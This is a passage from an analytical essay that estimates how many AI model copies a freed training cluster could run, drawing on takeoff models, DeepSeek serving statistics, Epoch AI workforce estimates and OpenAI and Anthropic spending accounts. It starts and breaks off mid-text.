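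Setting c to 1 is a generous estimate of the gain in labor. Under the standard recipe, a model trained with ten times the compute has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so the same chips produce less than a third as many tokens. For total output to rise tenfold, each token has to be worth about 32 times as much. That is plausible for a hard problem that the old model could solve only after dozens of attempts, but not for a routine email.

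Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the tradeoff usually covers only a few orders of magnitude, that every task needs some minimum amount of compute, and that beyond some scale, more training doesn't make a model better at it. They also leave out the effect on prices, which would reduce the gains as AI output grew.

Epoch AI's essay then applies the formula to an imaginary economy in which AI systems manufacture computer chips. A fixed fraction q of the chip stock K trains models, and the rest runs them:

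$$\frac{dK}{dt} = (1-q)\,K\,T^c, \qquad \frac{dT}{dt} = qK$$

In this modeled economy, growth accelerates because more chips lead to better AI models, which in turn increase chip production. Training never finishes, so no cluster is ever freed, and the running copies improve continuously rather than in a jump.

*GATE* makes the same simplification. The compute behind its largest model grows continuously, by whatever amount a planner assigns to training at each moment. *GATE* justifies this on the grounds that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total. That is reasonable for forecasting economic growth over decades, but GATE has no point at which a training run ends, so it can't be used to test for a sudden surge.

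In GATE, a developer can use extra chips to give each task more compute. Multiplying the compute for each task by ι is equivalent to multiplying training compute by $\iota^{1/m}$, with m between 1 and 2. If m were 2 and a developer used a fivefold expansion entirely to have its copies think longer, they would do about as well on hard tasks as if they had been trained with 2.2 times the compute. The number of copies would not change. GATE limits this exchange to a few orders of magnitude, beyond which a larger training run is needed.

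Models of this type can also start from very different splits. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* reports that GATE puts 90% of compute in training in 2024 and 70% in 2028, and compares this with Dean's estimate of about 40% for 2024. These shares describe chips in use at the same time, so they convert directly into expansion factors. If all the remaining compute were used for serving and the developer moved every training chip to serving, the expansion factor would be 10 at a 90% training share, 3.3 at 70% and 1.7 at 40%.

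### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulates how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation combines capital, labor and compute at each step to produce goods and services, hardware research and software research. These outputs determine how much capital and compute are available at the next step and how many tasks AI can automate, while labor follows a path set outside the model.

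Davidson assumes that once investors and governments "wake up" to the value of AI, the largest training run's share of the world's compute roughly triples each year until it reaches about 10%, and the share running AI systems that do software research rises to about 20%. The full *Takeoff speeds report* gives 30% of the world's compute for four months as an example of the 10% share.

Such a run leaves 70% of the world's compute for everything else, so when it ends, that compute grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4. The 20% that runs software researchers would grow by a factor of 2.5 if it received all the freed chips. Both increases are much smaller than the elevenfold jump in the earlier example of a developer with few customers.

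Davidson's best guess is that training AGI, an AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks, would take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that running one copy would take 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He concludes that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time it trains the first one. Karnofsky's formula gives nearly the same number for the training cluster alone, because the chips needed for a four-month run of 10³⁶ FLOP could run about 9.5 trillion copies. According to a comment under *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a forum post on Davidson's model, training one such system by default takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running it for a working year. The cost of running copies therefore hardly limits demand for them.

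These figures depend heavily on how much compute training requires. Davidson warns that if training AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. A four-month run of 10²⁸ FLOP would free enough compute for about 95,000 copies, at the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. A footnote in the full report gives a far more cautious estimate than the 10 trillion, with the world typically able to run 10 billion copies less than two years after the first AGI, partly because AI would by then be improving chips and software very quickly.

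Davidson assumes no delay between developing a system and deploying it, but his treatment of inference makes a huge jump on release less likely. If the world has enough chips to run trillions of copies of an AGI, it has enough to run a weaker system for a very long time on each task. In his example, a developer trains a system with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the AGI requirement, and then runs it on enough compute for 100 billion full AGIs. It might get the output of a billion of them. He thinks this could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. More spare hardware therefore lets weaker models start doing the work sooner, which leaves less to change when the stronger model arrives.

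In his simulations, the transition from 20% to 100% takes about three years at the median and less than ten months in the fastest tenth of cases. Much of the speed in the fast cases comes from a developer moving a large share of the world's chips into one training run, before there is a cluster to free.

### What the models assume about developers

GATE's benevolent planner maximizes the consumption of a representative household. Davidson doesn't model the incentives to invest, and he calls his assumptions about how spending changes "hacky". A model needs customers and prices to represent a company's decision more closely.

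*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models spending on both training and inference. A single firm with no competitors chooses the number of parameters n, the number of training tokens d and the number of tokens t that it sells. If E is the number of operations a dollar buys, training costs 6nd/E and inference costs 2nt/E, so the ratio of training to inference spending is 3d/t. The two are equal only if the firm sells three tokens for every token it trained on. Nothing in the model makes this happen, since how much the firm sells depends on demand.

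They also assume that a model improves only when parameters and data grow together. Under that assumption, training a small model on extra data saves nothing, so the firm can't use the method Erdil describes for reducing inference costs.

In this economic model, each customer buys only if the AI model's quality passes a threshold. When demand rises with the logarithm of quality, each doubling of the training data adds roughly the same number of tokens to sales. Training data therefore grows faster than sales, and training's share of spending rises as AI models get bigger. The training cluster would keep growing relative to the serving fleet unless the market itself were growing.

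Hao and Merrill compared the profit-maximizing choice of the firm in their model with actual trends in training spending. With logarithmic demand, developers are spending more on training than would maximize profit. The trends fit if demand is almost proportional to quality, with a parameter value of about −0.77, where −1 would mean exactly proportional. But they found that value by assuming that developers already maximize profit. The same spending could come from a race with competitors, which a monopoly model excludes, or from overly optimistic investors. If the firm is short of training data instead of compute, the model can't explain current spending as profit-maximizing at all.

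OpenAI's roughly even split between development and serving in 2025 seems to match the parity rule, but using it as evidence raises a similar problem. Development includes much more than final training runs, while Erdil compares one model's training with all of its later use. A company could also reach an even split in a given year without trying to minimize costs.

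## Measurements of how many copies a cluster can run

The estimates so far assume a figure for how much compute each copy uses. In 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, published enough about its service to replace that assumption with a measurement for one developer.

### DeepSeek's fleet on one day in February 2025

DeepSeek reported 24 hours of statistics for the system that served V3, its general-purpose model, and R1, a reasoning model built from V3. The system ran on nodes of eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the disclosure, and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) gives the same daily totals, but both copied DeepSeek's numbers, so they don't confirm each other.

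| DeepSeek's figures, noon 27 February to noon 28 February 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Average nodes in use | 226.75 (1,814 chips) |
| Peak nodes in use | 278 (2,224 chips) |
| Tokens read | 608 billion, of which 342 billion came from a cache |
| Tokens written | 168 billion |
| Writing speed of each stream | 20 to 22 tokens a second |
| Speed of one node | about 73,700 tokens a second when reading, or 14,800 when writing |

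The cached tokens are text the system had already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, so it could load the results from disk instead of recomputing them.

Dividing the day's written tokens by the number of seconds in a day, and then by the speed of one stream, gives the average number of streams:

$$\frac{168 \times 10^9}{86{,}400} \approx 1.94\ \text{million tokens per second}, \qquad \frac{1.94 \times 10^6}{21} \approx 93{,}000\ \text{streams}$$

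That is about 51 streams per chip. The totals also match the speeds per node. Writing 1.94 million tokens a second takes about 131 nodes and reading 7.04 million takes about 95, which add up to roughly the average of 227 nodes in use. So DeepSeek used about 42% of its fleet to read text, which the Llama 3 calculation left out. That calculation assumed 2,000 written tokens a second per chip, while DeepSeek's chips averaged about 1,070 with a larger model. At the 40 tokens a second that the forum writer assumed for each copy, DeepSeek's chips could have run at most 27 copies each, rather than 50.

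DeepSeek reportedly trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Because the training and serving chips were of the same type, the expansion factor is easy to work out:

$$1 + \frac{2{,}048}{1{,}814} \approx 2.1 \quad \text{(average fleet)}, \qquad 1 + \frac{2{,}048}{2{,}224} \approx 1.9 \quad \text{(peak fleet)}$$

The training cluster could have added about 105,000 streams to the 93,000 already running. That would be a big improvement for a company short of capacity, but far from a new workforce of millions.

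The factor of 2 compares a training cluster with a serving fleet measured about two months after DeepSeek released V3. DeepSeek may have had far fewer users on the day of the release. If it was using a quarter as many serving chips then, the factor on that day would have been about 5.5. But 2 could also be too high, because DeepSeek moves serving chips to research and training at night, so some of the 2,048 chips may also be in the serving count.

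### Faster streams and longer contexts

Each of DeepSeek's streams wrote at about 21 tokens a second, a little over twice the rough estimate for human thought. Running streams faster greatly reduces a chip's total output, because a chip produces the most when it processes many requests together, which slows each one. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, measures this tradeoff for R1 with requests that read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000. At 50 tokens a second for each user, its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 tokens a second per chip, compared with a peak of 2,965 across all settings. For the older H100, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 at that speed, compared with a peak of 1,376.

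Even these rates overstate the number of copies. SemiAnalysis's prices per million total tokens match the rates only if the rates count tokens read and written together. Eight ninths of the tokens in the test are read, so an H200 writes only about 109 tokens a second, enough for two streams. A cluster of 2,048 H200s would carry about 4,500 streams at the same speed. On H100s, one stream takes about six chips. DeepSeek does much better on its own service, partly because its streams are slower and more than half of what it reads comes from the cache. But a forecast can't combine copies working at ten times human speed with 50 copies per chip.

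Agents, which are models that carry out a job over many steps using tools such as a code editor, produce yet another kind of load. In a 2026 benchmark called AA-AgentPerf, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to find how many a system can run at once while keeping each one fast enough. According to NVIDIA, the requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000, and each tool call includes a simulated wait with a median of one second.

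Forkast, a trade news site, reports a result of 91,507 agents per megawatt for Nvidia's GB300 rack, with each agent writing 20 tokens a second. If each chip and its share of the rack draw about two kilowatts, that is roughly 180 agents per chip. This is higher than DeepSeek's 51 partly because the chips and software are newer, and partly because agents spend time waiting for programs to finish. While one agent waits, the chip can work for another, so a cluster can host more agents than the number of text streams it can generate at once.

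Memory may then become the limit, because each agent has its own context, the text it has read and written so far. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that agents with long contexts now dominate the traffic on commercial serving systems, and that more than 95% of what such agents read comes from the cache. An agent mostly rereads its own history, which takes little computation, but storing that history takes up memory.

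Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an index that rates hardware for this kind of work on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The index's standard workload gives each request 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the index. DeepSeek's streams averaged about 5,000 tokens of context. If memory were the only limit, contexts 52 times as long would cut the 105,000 streams on V3's training cluster to about 2,000.

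Developers are working on this problem. NVIDIA says DeepSeek's V4 models need 90% less cache memory and 73% less computation per token than V3.2, an intermediate version. A 90% memory saving would raise the number of streams from 2,000 back to 20,000.

The expansion factor also changes under Epoch AI's index, in which one GB300 chip equals eight H200s. If a developer serves users with 100,000 H200s and frees 100,000 GB300s from training, the factor is 2 when counting chips and 9 when counting agents. If the developer instead trains on the H200s and serves on the GB300s, the factor for agents is only about 1.1. A developer that trains on its newest chips and serves on older ones could have a much larger overhang than one would estimate by counting its chips. However, the index gives modeled capacity, and when Epoch AI checked it against an actual AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about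 half the predicted throughput.

### From streams to workers

A stream writes tokens at some speed, and an employer wants finished tasks. Converting one into the other takes an estimate of how many tokens the model needs to do what a person does in a day. Let C be the number of streams, r the tokens each writes per second, p the share of those tokens that goes into attempts that succeed, and h the tokens that a successful attempt at one person's workday takes. Then the number of workers is

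$$W = \frac{C \times r \times 86{,}400 \times p}{h}$$

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated h in two ways. The first assumes that one of the model's tokens is worth one token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second uses software tasks from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so a full workday takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the first estimate.

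The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes 57.6 million tokens for a month of 160 working hours, or 2.9 million a day. The table applies all these values to DeepSeek's 168 billion tokens a day, assuming every attempt succeeds.

| Tokens per human workday | DeepSeek's serving fleet | Added by V3's training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (human thinking speed) | 700,000 workers | 790,000 |
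| 800,000 (METR tasks, low) | 210,000 | 237,000 |
| 2.9 million (01.me) | 58,000 | 66,000 |
| 8 million (METR tasks, high) | 21,000 | 24,000 |

One stream, running day and night, therefore does the work of between a quarter of a worker and seven and a half workers. If half the attempts fail, these numbers halve, and someone has to check which attempts failed. The METR rows also use GPT-5's token counts, but R1 was an earlier, weaker model that would have failed at many of those tasks no matter how many tokens it used. So the table gives the workforce size only for tasks the model can do.

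The expansion factor is the same in every row, as long as the freed chips do the same kind of work. The cluster adds 1.13 workers for every one the serving fleet already supplies.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

Epoch AI used this conversion to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with its 2025 hardware. It estimated the number of tokens in two ways. Using press reports, it first estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users, which is enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. It also estimated 20 trillion tokens a day from usage, by counting about 4 billion daily ChatGPT messages at 4,000 tokens each and adding 25% for companies that pay to use the models in their own software.

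Combining the two, Epoch AI estimated a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google reportedly processed about 35 trillion a day at the time, so the figure is at least plausible. Those 19 trillion tokens equal the work of 80 million people based on human thinking speed, or 2.4 to 24 million based on GPT-5's token usage on the METR tasks. The overall median was 7 million people, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

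The top of this interval is 750 times the bottom. At the top, one company would have a workforce close to the hundreds of millions that Karnofsky expected from a far larger cluster, while at the bottom it would have fewer workers than a large retailer. Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing compute by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and got only about 100,000 workers.

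All 7 million AI workers run on the chips that were already serving users. Moving all of OpenAI's other chips to the same work would add about 9 million, but OpenAI would have to stop its research. If the final training run used a fifth of those other chips, finishing it would free enough hardware for about 1.8 million more workers, an increase of a quarter. Epoch AI points out that even 7 million is small compared with the world's working population. Only roughly 10,000 people work at the leading laboratories, though, so an extra 1.8 million would matter most if OpenAI kept them for its own research.

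01.me's estimate of 6.8 million AI workers is similar to Epoch AI's, but it covers the whole world in early 2026. One of its three methods calculates how many digital employees the main AI companies' annual revenue of about $90 billion would pay for. This method counts workers that customers are already buying, while Epoch AI counts workers that hardware could support, so the two estimates agree only by coincidence.

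Forecasts for later hardware are much larger. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many chips manufacturers can build from projected 2025–2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and multiply this by the number of agents each chip can run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If the same chips ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro, they could support about 1.9 billion agents.

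These numbers cover almost every AI chip the industry will have made over three years, including those used for training. That is enough to make a very large AI workforce physically possible by the end of 2027. But the chips arrive in successive shipments, and Li and Bye warn that delays in building data centers could hold them up further, so their projection is a steep rise over time.

### Models that reason longer

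All of these counts assume a number of tokens per task, which developers have been raising. Ord argues that a hundredfold increase in inference per task leaves 1% as many copies. This follows from the formula above, since multiplying h by 100 divides W by 100. The 105,000 streams on V3's training cluster would then complete as many tasks as 1,050 streams did before.

What makes this more than arithmetic is that a developer often has a choice between more training and more inference. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing them, in orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten):

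$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{OOMs of pre-training} + 0.7 \times \text{OOMs of inference}$$

By this rule, a hundredfold increase in inference compute improves a model about as much as 25 times more pre-training compute. Suppose one developer scales up pre-training. Under the standard recipe, its model has five times as many parameters, so each copy takes five times as much compute to run. If the training run lasts as long as before, the training cluster is 25 times larger and can host five times as many copies as the old cluster could. A second developer scales up inference instead and keeps the old cluster, which can now host 1% as many copies as before. The two models would be about equally capable, but the first developer could run 500 times as many copies on release day. The second developer presumably chose inference to avoid the cost of a much bigger cluster.

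Ord warns against relying too much on the rule. Extra inference helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods reach a point where more inference adds little. Developers can also save long reasoning for the problems that need it. If a tenth of tasks take a hundred times as much inference and the rest take the usual amount, the average rises about elevenfold and the cluster can still do 9% as many tasks. OpenAI ran its o3 model with 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model at the time, which shows how widely inference use can vary.

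The argument applies to inference at deployment, when the model is working for a user. Ord distinguishes this from inference during training, where a developer uses long reasoning to produce better training data or examples for the model to imitate. The developer does that reasoning only once. If the finished model can then give a good answer quickly, the number of copies a cluster can run doesn't fall.

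His example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It started with a neural network that suggested moves and judged positions. The program used the network to guide a search through thousands of possible continuations, which made it a much stronger player. After 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the network to predict in one step the moves it had found with the search. The improved network then guided the next round of searches. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search during play and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is about the level of a human professional.

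If language models can improve in the same way, freed clusters could run many copies of a much stronger model, and Ord expects the shock to be more abrupt. A laboratory could go through many rounds of training in secret, then release the last model. He doesn't know whether the method would work for language models, since it could stall early or need ever larger networks. He expects developers to use more inference both during training and at deployment, which would put the number of copies between the two cases.

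### Falling prices for the same work

The newest models use more inference on each task, but the price of any given level of ability keeps falling. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) used a large dataset of benchmark costs and found that the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year at the frontier. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported a faster decline of 47% a quarter, or a factor of about 13 a year, since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance, but the fastest drops were too recent to be sure they would last.

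If prices fall 13-fold a year, a task that uses 100 times as much inference would return to its old price in about 22 months. If they fall fivefold a year, it would take almost three years. Falling prices therefore restore the number of copies that Ord's argument removes, but gradually, after the release. Gundlach and colleagues also observe that much of the progress on benchmarks came from using more expensive models. When a new model comes out, its developer has to pay the release-day cost of each task because the cheaper version comes later.

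Price is also an imperfect guide to the number of copies a cluster can run. Some of the decline in price comes from better software or smaller models, which let an existing cluster run more copies, but some may come from newer chips or thinner profit margins, which don't increase the number of copies a developer can run on a cluster it already owns.

An AI worker can be worth paying for before its price falls. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour of debugging for $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. If the next model used ten times as many tokens on the same job at the same price per token, the job would cost $10 to $100, which might no longer be cheaper than hiring the engineer. To justify the extra cost, the new model would have to do something that GPT-5 couldn't.

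### The gap in evidence about closed models

The throughput measurements come from models whose weights anyone can download: V3 and R1 on DeepSeek's own service, and R1, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 on test systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot load one onto a rack and count how many streams the rack runs.

Epoch AI had to guess how many parameters GPT-5 uses for each token (its active parameters), and chose a range of 50 to 300 billion. It also assumed that OpenAI's chips achieve between 5% and 30% of their peak speed. Each range spans a factor of six, so together they could change the estimated number of tokens per day by a factor of 36. Memory limits, which Epoch AI represents only through lower utilization, could widen the range further for agents with long contexts.

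Epoch AI's count of agents on frontier models uses the cost of an hour of an agent's work and is 11 to 58 times lower than the count for V4 Pro on the same hardware. If the closed models take that much more compute, a freed training cluster would host relatively few copies. If much of the difference is profit margin, the developer could run many more copies for its own use than Epoch AI's count implies. Published prices don't show how much of the difference is compute and how much is margin. A developer could settle the question by publishing its tokens per second per node, as DeepSeek did.

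## Company accounts of compute spent on training and serving

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the serving speeds of their leading models, but both have shown accounts to investors, so outsiders know a good deal about their spending. Spending can roughly stand in for chips. In the expansion factor, a developer's spending on serving replaces S, and its spending on development, or on final training runs alone, replaces F.

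The table covers four developers. Epoch AI built the OpenAI figures from press reports. Denain and Wu worked out the figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, from documents the companies published before listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), an analysis of the IPO prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026.

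| Developer and period | Development compute | Serving compute | Serving's share | Final runs as a share of development compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about half | no estimate |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion for paying customers, up to $0.12 billion for free users | 44%, or 49% with free users | no estimate |
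| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion for paying customers, up to $0.64 billion for free users | 27%, or 34% with free users | no estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | no estimate | no estimate | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | no estimate | no estimate | 12.3% |

Serving grew from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending to about half, while the share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to paying customers fell from 44% to 27%, even though its revenue grew fourteenfold. One company's split in one year therefore does not reliably predict another company's.

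### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September of that year and that journalists saw. According to those documents, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also recorded $1 billion for research compute, which it was amortizing, or spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period, in which case the research compute OpenAI used in 2024 would have cost $2 billion. Adding this to the training compute gives $5 billion for development.

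The amortization assumption has only a modest effect on serving's share of the total. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, development would come to $6 billion and serving's share would fall from 26% to 23%. If it hadn't spread the cost at all, serving's share would rise to 31%.

The documents also relied on projections for the last three months of the year. Epoch AI found the total believable because $1.8 billion of inference would leave a margin of about half on OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. The more serious gap is the inference Microsoft ran with OpenAI's models on its own hardware, for products such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks this inference was significant but perhaps smaller than OpenAI's own. If the two were equal, serving would have taken 42% of the combined compute.

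### The audited accounts for 2025

Epoch AI's roughly even split for 2025 seems to conflict with OpenAI's audited accounts for that year. OpenAI has not filed the accounts with a regulator, but the technology writer Ed Zitron reported them in June 2026 and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. The costs included $19.18 billion for research and development and $7.5 billion for cost of revenue, which is what a company spends directly on delivering its products.

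Reading research and development as training, and cost of revenue as serving, gives a split of 72% to 28%. On that reading, the expansion factor would be 3.6 if OpenAI moved all its compute to serving, compared with about 2 on Epoch AI's figures.

Research and development and cost of revenue add up to $26.7 billion, but OpenAI reportedly spent only $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That figure fits the testimony of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI calls triple the 2025 amount. So at least $10.7 billion of the two lines went to things other than cloud compute. Most of this must be in research and development, because about 81% of cost of revenue went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Under US accounting rules, research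 and development expense includes the salaries and stock awards of research staff, along with purchases such as data and outside services. OpenAI competes for some of the most expensive engineers in the world, so a very large pay bill is to be expected.

It is harder to tell where the cost of answering free users appears in the accounts. Companies often treat free use as a way of winning customers and book it under sales and marketing. If OpenAI does so, its cost of revenue understates its spending on serving. OpenAI's costs outside research and development and cost of revenue came to about $7.3 billion. That total also covered advertising, sales staff and administration, so inference for free users probably cost well below that.

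The table divides the reported $16 billion under three assumptions. The $2 billion for free users is an illustration.

| Assumption | Inference | Development | Expansion factor if all development compute is freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of cost of revenue is inference | $7.5 billion | $8.5 billion | 2.1 |
| Only the 81% that went to Microsoft is inference | $6.1 billion | $9.9 billion | 2.6 |
| All of cost of revenue is inference, and free users take another $2 billion | $9.5 billion | $6.5 billion | 1.7 |

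Serving's share ranges from 38% to 59%, so the audited accounts are compatible with Epoch AI's estimate. The 72% figure describes OpenAI's spending, much of which went to people.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic reports its spending on compute and infrastructure separately, which makes the split between training and serving easier to work out. It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware compared this with Anthropic's cost of revenue, $2.38 billion, which mainly covers running its model, Claude, for paying customers. Serving those customers took at most 27% of the compute and infrastructure spending, since cost of revenue can also include items other than compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most another $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

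Anthropic's total compute spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its serving costs rose only 2.3-fold. Development accounted for about 71% of the increase in spending. Anthropic says that customers want more compute than it has, so a lack of buyers doesn't explain serving's low share.

The revenue figures suggest that Anthropic gave up substantial revenue to keep developing new models. In the first half of 2026 it earned $6.80 for each dollar of serving cost, up from $1.14 a year earlier. Extra serving capacity would probably have earned less than the average, because Anthropic would have had to find less eager customers or cut prices. But even at half the average rate, each dollar moved from research to serving would have brought in $3.40 of revenue, and Anthropic still kept about two thirds of its compute in development. A company that makes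 this choice in ordinary months is unlikely to move all its research compute to serving customers when a training run ends.

Anthropic's spending also grew very quickly, nearly tripling between the first and third quarters of 2026. It spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Subtracting the nine-month and quarterly totals in Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, gives about $2.9 billion for the last quarter of 2025. The same method gives $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $5.6 billion for the second, and Anthropic reported $9.9 billion for the third.

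Anthropic is set to add more capacity. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026. This averages almost $17.5 billion a quarter, well above what it spent in the third quarter.

### How much goes to final training runs

Denain and Wu estimated the share of development compute that three companies used for final training runs. They matched each company's spending on development compute over a year with the models it released one quarter later, because developers use the compute some months before release. They then estimated the FLOP used in each model's final run and converted it into dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They estimated that final runs accounted for about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in development compute spending in 2024.

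The share ranged from 9.6% of development compute at OpenAI to 22.6% at MiniMax, although OpenAI spent 35 times as much on development as MiniMax. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, for its video model Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the development spending still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's 12.3% covers only compute bought from outside suppliers. Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment, so its true share may be lower.

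Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier devote more of their compute to final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which experiments are worth doing. MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai doesn't, but Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a follower would have a larger overhang relative to its serving fleet, but not necessarily a large workforce. MiniMax's entire development budget would pay for about 8,000 chips running all year at $2 per chip-hour. Those chips could run around 410,000 streams at the 51 streams per chip that DeepSeek achieved.

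Denain and Wu warn that their percentages measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, with more failed jobs and more waiting, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Spending is the better measure for estimating an overhang, because a chip that sat idle between two experiments is just as available for serving as one that worked constantly, and a developer normally pays the same for both.

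### Expansion factors from the accounts

The table uses 1 + F/S to calculate expansion factors from the figures above. No company has published such a factor. The OpenAI rows for 2024 use the rounded serving compute figure of $2 billion. With $1.8 billion, the factors would be about 1.3 and 3.8. The last column gives the time OpenAI would need to expand its fleet by each factor at its recent growth rate of roughly fourfold a year.

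| Case | S | F | Expansion factor | Equivalent growth of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024, final runs only | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | 1.25 | 2 months |
| OpenAI 2024, all development | $2 billion | $5 billion | 3.5 | 11 months |
| OpenAI 2025, all development | $8 billion | $8 billion | 2 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026, all development | $3.0 billion | $5.9 billion | 3.0 | 9 to 10 months |

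If Anthropic used a tenth of its development compute for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, freeing that tenth would multiply its serving compute by about 1.2. Freeing all of its development compute would multiply serving compute by 3.0, or by 3.8 if compute for free users is counted as development instead of serving.

Developers could reach the factors of 2 to 3.5 only by stopping all their research. The factor of 1.25 is closer to what the end of a training run makes available, but it is too low because it averages a run of a few months over a full year's spending.

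OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gives a better idea of the size of the jump. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, probably from May to September 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's whole fleet grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If it grew at a steady rate, it had about 278,000 when the run ended. If 26% of them were serving users, S was about 73,000, and the expansion factor was

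$$1 + \frac{40{,}000}{73{,}000} \approx 1.5 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 1 + \frac{100{,}000}{73{,}000} \approx 2.4$$

This factor assumes that serving used the same share of the fleet all year and that money spent on serving bought the same chips as money spent on research. But it is probably the most realistic of these factors, because it compares one cluster with the chips serving users on roughly the day the cluster became free.

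OpenAI could not have used the whole factor on a new model. It released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, about five months after the run probably ended. In that time, at the growth rates in Epoch AI's estimates, new hardware added around 220,000 H100-equivalents to the fleet, more than twice the upper estimate for the freed training cluster.

The factors also shrink if S includes chips that other companies run. Epoch AI estimates that counting the hardware on which Microsoft serves OpenAI's models would raise OpenAI's 2025 total by about 25%, and by 50% at most. All of this added compute is for serving, so the 25% estimate would raise S from $8 billion to $12 billion and lower the factor from 2 to 1.7. Counting cloud companies' use of Claude would also add about 25% to Anthropic's total, lowering its factor from 3.0 to 2.1. The lower factors measure growth in the total supply of AI labor, while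 the higher ones measure growth in the labor that a developer could direct itself.

### How many chips each laboratory has

Epoch AI estimates companies' chip fleets from their disclosures of electrical power where available, and otherwise from financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own studies of data centers. The table gives its estimates for the end of 2025. The last column divides each median by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's reference figure for the AI chips operating worldwide at the time.

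| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, median | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
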